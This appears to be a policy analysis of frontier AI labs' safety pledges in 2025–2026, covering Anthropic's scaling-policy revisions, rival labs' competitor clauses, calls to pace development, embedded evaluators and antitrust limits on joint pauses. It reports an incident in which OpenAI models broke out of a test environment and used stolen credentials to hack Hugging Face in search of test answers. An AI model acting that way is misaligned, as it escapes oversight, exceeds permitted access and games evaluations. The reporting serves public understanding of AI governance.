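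Version 3.4 narrowed the AI research threshold so that it does not cover a case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress dry up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case because the policy is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The new version also requires that at least 200 employees receive complete Risk Reports, rather than everyone with ordinary clearance, though the others still receive a version with few deletions.

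Anthropic has met several of its Roadmap goals. One was to become, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways round its own weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic reported reaching this goal on 6 October in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Non-binding goals can evidently produce useful work, but Anthropic chose this one when it was moderately confident of reaching it, so its success is a poor guide to what the company would do if a goal required it to give up a release.

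### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, made an exception for competitors' behaviour, putting it in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI put one in its Preparedness Framework two months later. Both came after Anthropic had broadened its own exception and before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

OpenAI's clause is more specific. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

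The requirement to stay ahead of the rival limits a race to the bottom. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on some scale and a rival's rate 4, OpenAI may drop to 5. A rival with the same rule could not use that drop to justify going lower, because it would have to stay above 5 and is already at 4. But a rival with no such rule can drop to 2, and OpenAI may then drop to 3.

Google DeepMind's clause is much looser. The company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, since they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. It added that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. It did not say how many others would have to do so, how similar their frameworks would have to be, or what evidence it would need.

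| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Strong or clear evidence about competitors makes Anthropic's duties stricter | A competitor's confirmed release without comparable safeguards allows OpenAI to relax its own | Other developers' failure to adopt similar protocols may affect its own adoption |
| **Required disclosure** | How competitors compare, how this affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and what Anthropic did to warn the public and seek regulation | A public acknowledgement, and information showing that OpenAI remains more protective | None specific to this clause; the company aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
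| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if the comparison with competitors plays a major role | OpenAI's leadership, on advice from an internal safety group and with oversight from a board committee | Internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council |

Anthropic's disclosure duty applies when the company considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies its decision partly by comparison with other developers. Its board and Trust do not have to approve every Risk Report, so the extra approval is a real check. In all three companies, though, the people who decide whether a competitor's behaviour excuses the company's own are chosen by the company or help to govern it.

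### One model under three policies

Suppose a lab has trained a model that could replace a leading specialist in designing new biological weapons. The model's filters stop amateurs, but a well-funded team could probably bypass them or steal the model. A rival has already released a similar model with weaker filters.

Anthropic's 2023 rule would have required it to stop until its safeguards were ready, even if a competitor was careless, because that alone was not an extreme emergency. The 2024 exception would have let it lower its standard and go ahead in that case, while pressing the US government to act.

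Under version 3.4, Anthropic may release the model once it has extended protections of ASL-3 strength to the new uses. It must also identify the worst threats and send policymakers recommendations on how to detect them. It must publish a risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed. If it relies on the rival's release to justify its own, the rules on disclosure and approval apply. Appendix A does not require a delay, even if the rival's filters are excellent, because "highly capable" refers only to AI research. A model can be extremely dangerous in biology without triggering either promise to delay. If even the ASL-3 protections were not ready, Anthropic would be failing to follow its own plan, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether it would then pause.

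OpenAI would normally have to finish its safeguards before release, but here it could probably use its exception if its filters stayed stronger than the rival's and a second dangerous model would add little to the risk. Google DeepMind would normally wait for an internal body to approve its safety case, but its clause allows it to depart from that process under unspecified conditions.

If the rival's safeguards are strong instead, OpenAI loses its exception and has to wait. Google DeepMind would have little excuse not to wait too. Anthropic would only have to make a significant effort to copy any safeguards it could match at similar cost. So for biological weapons, OpenAI's 2025 text is stricter than Anthropic's current one. That ranking changes if the model crosses Anthropic's AI research threshold and every rival at that level has strong safeguards, because Anthropic must then wait until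 it has caught up with them.

### A pledge that weakened as its trigger approached

The dates of Anthropic's changes fit commitment failure quite well.

| Date | Change | How close the trigger was |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below | Less than two months before the first ASL-3 model |
| 14 May 2025 | Excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security must prevent | Eight days before Anthropic released that model |
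| 24 February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause, and replaced its lower AI research threshold with a higher one | Two weeks after Anthropic said that ruling out the lower threshold was getting harder |
| 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the new AI research threshold | Four months before Anthropic said it had met it |

Critics noticed the pattern before the largest change. In May 2025, on the day TIME reported that a new Claude model would be the first to trigger ASL-3, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum published *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

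The February 2026 change is the most suspicious. It removed the lower threshold, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February, two weeks before the removal, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

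The dates are weaker evidence against Anthropic than they appear in a table. People learn most about a rule when they are about to apply it, so even an honest company would make many of its corrections then. Anthropic argued that insiders mattered little at ASL-3 because the main danger was a very large number of users with access to a poorly guarded model. It had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 before its policy required one. After narrowing the AI research threshold in July, it still declared in November that it had met the threshold, which a company that only wanted to avoid its own rule would not have done.

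In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described the danger of pausing alone while careless rivals raced ahead, but wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". It kept the sentence in version 3.4. By its own account, then, no competitor had yet forced it to choose between its promise and its place in the race, and the one demanding level it had reached had been manageable. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to face that choice later. This was better than breaking the promise when the choice came, but it also meant that nobody found out what Anthropic would have lost by pausing or whether other companies would have responded.

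The collective action problem explains why Anthropic would want an exception for careless rivals, but its policy already had one. In February, Anthropic changed its default for when nobody knows how careful its rivals are. Under the old policy, it kept its strict safeguards unless it could show that a competitor lacked them. Under the new one, it keeps only its basic safeguards unless strong evidence shows that competitors have better ones or that it is well ahead. Labs know little about each other, so this change matters more than the fact that both policies depend on rivals.

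### The case for a correction

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to claim that its own model added little risk even if it added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and a promise that informed readers don't believe cannot reassure a competitor.

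A conditional promise can be more credible because the company may still want to keep it when the time comes, but only if the labs are in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's conditional promise would be as fragile as the old one. Anthropic can change the policy with its board's approval after consulting the Trust, and it only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

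Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether a lone pause would raise the total risk. Suppose a careful lab adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and each of its two rivals adds three, for a total of about seven. If the careful lab stops, it no longer adds its point, but its customers and staff may move to the rivals, which may also feel less pressure to be careful. If each rival's share then rises to 3.6 points, the total becomes about 7.2 and the pause has made things worse. The pause reduces the total risk only if each rival's share stays below about 3.5 points.

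But the old promise applied only when Anthropic's safeguards were not ready. Then its own model might also add three points, for a total of nine. Pausing would lower the total to 7.2, even on the more pessimistic assumption about the rivals. The argument against pausing alone is therefore weakest in the situation the promise was written for.

A similar model from a rival weakens this objection for some dangers but not others. Someone who wants help with a weapon can already use the rival's model, so a second one may add little danger. But each poorly controlled system is another that a lab could lose control of, whatever its rivals have released.

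Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act on the collective action problem itself. If Anthropic instead acknowledges a high risk in a Risk Report and then justifies a release, the report will not get the same attention. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example when they weaken their own promises. They argue that if Anthropic considers regulation the solution, it should campaign harder for it. In the meantime, they say, it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability.

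Anthropic has since held models back though no rule required it. It restricted Mythos for months, and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in late November Amodei disclosed a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These decisions suggest that the company did not drop its promise to release everything as fast as possible. They also weaken its reason for dropping the promise, because Anthropic was still at the front of the field after holding Mythos back for months. But delaying a release slows a company less than halting training, since it can keep using the model for its own research.

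The rewrite looks like a reasonable correction that went further than it needed to. Anthropic had good reason to withdraw a promise that might have meant stopping indefinitely for safeguards that no company can build. But it could still have promised a limited delay, such as three months, whenever its safeguards were not ready and it did not know how careful its rivals were. Competitors would have had a definite promise to respond to, and Anthropic would have known in advance the most it could lose.

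Every version of the pledges is based on the assumption that safeguards are the main thing a race puts at risk. Under all three companies' frameworks, a developer whose safeguards are ready may go as fast as it likes. Anthropic has begun to treat speed as a separate problem. In a roadmap of 19 October 2026, it wrote that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development, and it plans to publish a framework for doing so by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

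## The 2026 calls to slow down

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, discussed the speed of AI progress at the World Economic Forum in Davos nine months before Anthropic announced its plan for a framework on pace. Both said they would prefer a slower approach to AGI. Hassabis thought slowing down would take international coordination, and Amodei said it was hard to do while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed. By the end of November 2026, Amodei was proposing a law that would let the government stop a lab from training a model.

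### Anthropic's conditions for a slowdown

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, wrote its 4 June call for a way to pause AI development. They used company records to argue that AI was already speeding up AI research. Quartz reported that Claude accounted for more than 80% of code contributions, and that engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Lines of code and employees' estimates both indicated higher output, but they are rough measures of research progress.

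Clark and Favaro did not propose that Anthropic stop, arguing that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation they wanted. A credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They expected this to be difficult, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead.

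Each lab would be tempted to keep working while the others paused, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Verification would reduce that temptation only if the other labs could catch a cheating lab and resume work before its lead grew beyond a few weeks. Even a lead of a few weeks is worth more when the leading model is helping to build the next one.

Anthropic promised to organise talks with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies, and to publish the results. It did not promise to slow down if the others met its conditions.

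### What the employees asked for

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials and software flaws to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan reported that the break-in alarmed people inside and outside the labs. On 28 July, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

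The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible later.

Nolan reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by 29 July. A version of the website that listed 1,171 signatories gave no totals by company, but the 20 names at the top included senior figures.

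| Employer | Among the first 20 names | Most senior signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Amodei, chief executive, and four other co-founders |
| OpenAI and its foundation | 4 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 4 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, a vice-president for safety |
| Meta | 3 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Dawn Song, a vice-president for research |
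| Thinking Machines | 1 | John Schulman, chief scientist |

Amodei was the only chief executive among the 20. Prominent people seem to come first on the list, so the 20 don't reliably show how the other 1,151 were divided between companies.

Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge is useful in an assurance game, because a public list that includes chief scientists from three competitors makes each lab a little more confident that the others would cooperate, but it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. The statement is better evidence of what researchers want than of what their employers would do.

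Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government got involved.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which, he wrote, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought that even an extra year or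 two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

| Step | What would happen | Whom it would bind | What Anthropic promised alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's would check safety practices and training, and report incidents | One company at a time, until governments require it of all | To do it now |
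| 2. Democratic coordination | Labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Several companies, with government help where the law gets in the way | Nothing specific |
| 3. Global coordination | Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to verification | States | Nothing, since only states can do it |

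The step that Anthropic took alone does not slow development. An evaluator working inside the company can report that a training run is reckless but cannot stop it. The first step is valuable because it makes the second, a speed limit agreed between labs, possible. Labs that agree to a limit will need someone to check that the others are keeping to it. The first step partly meets the condition on verification that Clark and Favaro set in June.

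Amodei also set a limit on the second step, coordination among democracies. If American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, he wrote, Chinese projects would "pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". If that lead is eight months, coordination could gain at most about that much time, less than the year or two he hoped for. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or from an agreement with China.

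He wanted to lengthen the lead through export controls on chips. The lead might also grow without the controls, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to learn if those models improved more slowly. The White House has made a small start on the third step by setting up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline may help contain an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

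### Nine hours of agreement

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leading labs replied the same day. The essay appeared at 10 a.m., and within about an hour Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

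Musk's reply surprised people in the industry because he had stayed out of the other recent calls, although he had signed the pause letter in 2023. Altman also offered something more concrete in an interview released that day, saying that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing the share sale doesn't oblige OpenAI to build models any more slowly.

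Late that night David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

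Anthropic acted quickly on its one promise. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each partner expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It acknowledges that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, or any settled way to fund them.

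On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members had company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

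Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions but could require METR to remove sensitive material, and that it used this power heavily on the first big report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

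That is a legitimate reason for anyone who wants to slow the field, and it also protects Anthropic's lead. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 similarly served two purposes. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what it contains.

METR did publicly contradict its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later in November Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold. The two judgements covered different models, so METR may not have changed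 Anthropic's mind, but an evaluator that existed only for show probably would not have published its disagreement.

Before this work appeared, SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not be a real check. Gyges objected that METR had too few staff, close social ties to people at the labs, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR itself had disclosed some of those ties and said that it worked from a research centre that also hosts lab employees.

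The staffing figures support part of this criticism. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put METR's effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people between 12 August and 29 October. The work had started a month before Amodei promised it. A team that size can examine one question closely but is too small to monitor a whole company. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

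Access also varied with the task. METR (2026) drafted the summary of a shorter evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could review and edit that summary before METR approved it, whereas a bank would not normally edit its supervisor's findings.

### The November proposals

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, setting out five principles for a law on frontier AI. He still thought that a full pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described the duties Amodei had in mind. Anthropic could point to something it was already doing for most of them.

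| Proposed legal duty | Anthropic's nearest voluntary step |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks whenever a lab starts training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Regular Risk Reports |
| Submit models to testing by the government or licensed outsiders; the government could block releases, training and internal use | Evaluations by METR and others, without a power to block |
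| Give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee | The METR team and the Accenture partnership |
| Wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones | A 14-day wait after training each model |
| Keep to a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Training of the next model delayed from November to January |

The power to block would go well beyond anything Anthropic had accepted voluntarily. It would cover models that a lab uses only for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement happens. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive blocking decisions.

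The waiting period allows the most exact comparison between what Anthropic does alone and what it thinks everyone should do. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days. Suppose a lab finishes a much better model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, its newest model can work on the next one for 106 of those days, but with a 90-day wait it can do so for only 30. Research would continue with the older model during the wait, so progress would not fall by the same proportion, but each model would contribute much less to its successor.

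Anthropic's own 14-day wait is therefore a real but small version of the 90-day rule. A collective action problem would produce roughly this gap, because the company accepts a short delay alone and asks for a longer one if everybody has to wait. The gap also fits a company that wants credit for going first while giving up little. Asking whether Anthropic would extend its wait to 30 or 60 days if a rival matched it could distinguish the two explanations.

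Stanton's account includes no number for the fifth principle, so nobody can tell whether a limit on the rate of progress would have restrained any lab in 2026. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted Anthropic's delay of its own training run.

Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding.

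The OpenAI proposal limits capability, while Amodei's waiting period limits speed. With only the capability limit, labs could race as fast as they liked to reach it, then compete to be first to prove they could safely pass it. The waiting period alone would slow labs down but still let them eventually build anything. The two could work together, but a government would have to decide which to write first.

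Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on keeping humans in control of AI. That week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

### Promises and requests

The speakers seem to agree much less when their statements are sorted by what each speaker commits to do. The table leaves out a voluntary accord that the labs signed at the White House on 29 September, which covers outside evaluation and other safeguards.

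| Speaker | Promised or done regardless of rivals | Promised if rivals do the same | Asked of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Embedded evaluators, a 14-day wait, one delayed training run | Support for joint limits, but no stated terms | The five legal duties, export controls and talks with China |
| Altman | No flotation in 2026, but nothing reported on pace | Support for shared limits, but no reported terms | Shared limits on superintelligence |
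| Hassabis | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | A global pact on human control |
| Musk | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported beyond agreeing with Amodei |
| The July signatories | Nothing | Nothing | Support for international work on pacing tools |

Most of the entries are requests. A request is weak evidence of a lab's sincerity when the government is unlikely to grant it, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was hurrying to act. A lab could then ask for strict limits with little risk of getting them. By late November such limits had become more likely, because the Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress and said they would make AI a priority. Amodei became more specific then, which counts slightly in his favour.

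The middle column is the emptiest, although a conditional promise is what the collective action explanation would lead one to expect. A usable one would name an action, a group of rivals and a way of checking. For example, Anthropic could offer to wait 60 days before using a new model for research if OpenAI, Google and SpaceX did the same and let evaluators confirm it. Each rival would then know that holding back would bring restraint in return. Anthropic's promises in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy are closer to this than anything in the two essays, but they depend on rivals' safeguards and leads, and set no common speed. (Competition law may explain some of the caution, since an offer to rivals to hold back together can look like an offer to form a cartel.)

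### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics from different political camps distrusted the labs' requests. In a left-leaning magazine, Timothy Noah thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026). In the conservative *National Review*, Terry described Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

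Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made the economic case after the November essay. He wrote that testing and audits are fixed costs, which large labs can absorb "especially when their product is a single model family", but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. If compliance cost $100 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it, and a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend all of it.

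Amodei's proposals cover frontier models, so a company that adapts a small model for an insurer should fall outside them. They would cover a start-up trying to reach the frontier, so Sacks has a point about those companies. VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify. If lawmakers agreed and extended the rules to small models, the rules would also cover the businesses that Sacks wants to protect.

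In September, Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, published *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepted that Amodei was sincere, but argued that all of the proposals benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise them when they got in its way. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

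Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on how lawmakers design it. An annual limit on how much each lab may improve its models would preserve the leader's advantage, which would suit Anthropic. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would let other labs catch up while the leader waits. Amodei's waiting period sounds more like the second kind because it applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", though much depends on the baseline for comparison. A government power to block training would probably also affect the leader first, since the leader is usually the first to build an alarming model. The waiting period and the blocking power would be odd requests if the only aim were to protect a lead.

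Karpf's point about Anthropic's stock market listing is harder to answer. Anthropic went public in November, whereas Altman had given safety as a reason for OpenAI to wait. OpenAI may also have had financial reasons, but its decision shows that even a company that badly needed money could delay. Still, going public would contradict Amodei's warnings only if it made Anthropic less careful, which is plausible given the pressure shareholders can put on a company.

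He also compared embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron. Bank supervisors have influence because governments can impose heavy fines. An evaluator without that backing, he argued, either earns a salary comparable to the lab's from the lab's funders, or earns a fraction of that and eventually applies for a job at the lab. METR's refusal of payment from Anthropic addresses the first problem but not the second. The Accenture partnership raises the first problem again, because Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI.

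Karpf had written that Amodei believed in trusting the industry to regulate itself, but in the November essay Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single defector could put the public at risk. Amodei proposed requiring evaluators by law, which would provide some of the enforcement that Karpf found missing.

Karpf would add liability. He cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thought the agency could do much more under existing law to hold AI companies responsible for harm. The five principles Stanton lists do not include making developers pay for the damage they cause. The omission doesn't prove opposition to liability, but a company troubled by harm to outsiders would have good reason to include it.

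### Why the labs did not simply slow down

Sacks's dare in September raised the objection that if the heads of the four leading labs all think development is too fast, they could slow it themselves. This objection does not depend on a theory of regulatory capture.

Anthropic had replied in June that a lone pause only changes who leads. This is plausible for a long halt by one lab, but less so when that lab is in front, since Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. A leader that slows down gives up its place, but it also gives its rivals less to chase and copy. Anthropic can't easily claim both that its lead speeds up its rivals and that slowing down would have no effect on them.

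A short delay also differs from a halt, because a lab with a three-month lead can wait six weeks and still be ahead. Anthropic did roughly that in November. The delay partly answers Sacks, since the company slowed a training run without waiting for a law. It also weakens the claim that competition left Anthropic no choice, and raises the question of why the company didn't do the same in June, when it first called for a brake.

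Amodei would presumably answer that the danger grew over the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in and the faster pace of AI research both support that. But OpenAI was responsible for the break-in, and Altman's reported replies in September and November included no delay to an OpenAI training run. He had agreed that frontier development needed pacing, and OpenAI could have started by delaying its next model.

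## What stood between the calls and a slowdown

A lab doesn't need anybody's permission to delay its next model. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) made the same point in September and listed the obstacles: competition, potential profits, a president who opposed new rules, and China. Antitrust law, the American name for competition law, is another obstacle because it can make it illegal for rivals to slow down together. Each lab is still free to slow down alone, but if it owes money for computing power, a delay costs it money whether or not its rivals delay too.

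### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically, or per se, without hearing the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output, such as three bakeries agreeing to bake fewer loaves, usually fall into this group.

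In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause in the same way, because the labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the labs.

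Much depends on how a pause works. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead considers several versions of this scheme and what would happen if Congress required a pause.

| How the labs slow down | Do rivals agree with each other? | Antitrust risk, on Felstead's analysis |
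|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | No | Little |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Indirectly | Easier to defend, but still resembles a joint restraint |
| The labs formally agree to pause | Yes | High |
| The labs obey a law that requires them to stop | No | Little |

Labs could trust a joint pause more if it included a firm promise, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating. But these features would also help to prove that an agreement existed, which could incriminate the labs, so the pause most likely to work would also carry the most legal risk.

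This may partly explain the labs' vagueness. In its June call for a way to pause, Anthropic wrote only that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the country, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when the other three companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They say slower progress would make their subscriptions less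 valuable.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies control its safety through private agreements. His clients don't object to the companies lobbying for regulation or an antitrust exemption, so they would presumably accept a slowdown that Congress ordered.

To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" is an opinion, and Altman's statement that the labs need to pace the frontier contains no date, model or limit. The companies' best defence may be that they had promised each other almost nothing. Their legal position would be worse if, after calling for a slowdown, they had slowed down at about the same time.

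Successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. Suppose that 50 million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less. They would have lost $300 million, and four companies would together owe them $900 million. That would be a serious expense for companies of this size, but it wouldn't ruin them. Felstead thinks their lawyers would also worry about years of litigation, further class actions and suits by state attorneys general, which a sympathetic federal government could not stop.

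No court appears to have ruled on the subscribers' claim by early December. The suit can still deter the labs, because they now know that public agreement alone is enough to get them sued.

### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay, where he asked the US government to mediate between the labs "or at least enable" their discussions by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

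The two positions are compatible if Altman meant work that a lab can do alone. ABC News reported that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting them. That requires an agreement only with the evaluators, but a common limit on the speed of progress requires one between labs. The waiver for conversations that Amodei asked for might not cover a contract to restrict output.

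The Trump administration disliked the idea of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) noted that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but the administration later took a similar line. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. This goes well beyond a narrow waiver for conversations, which makes the suspicion easier to understand.

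Some critics of the companies agreed with the administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Congress had been more receptive earlier in the year. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

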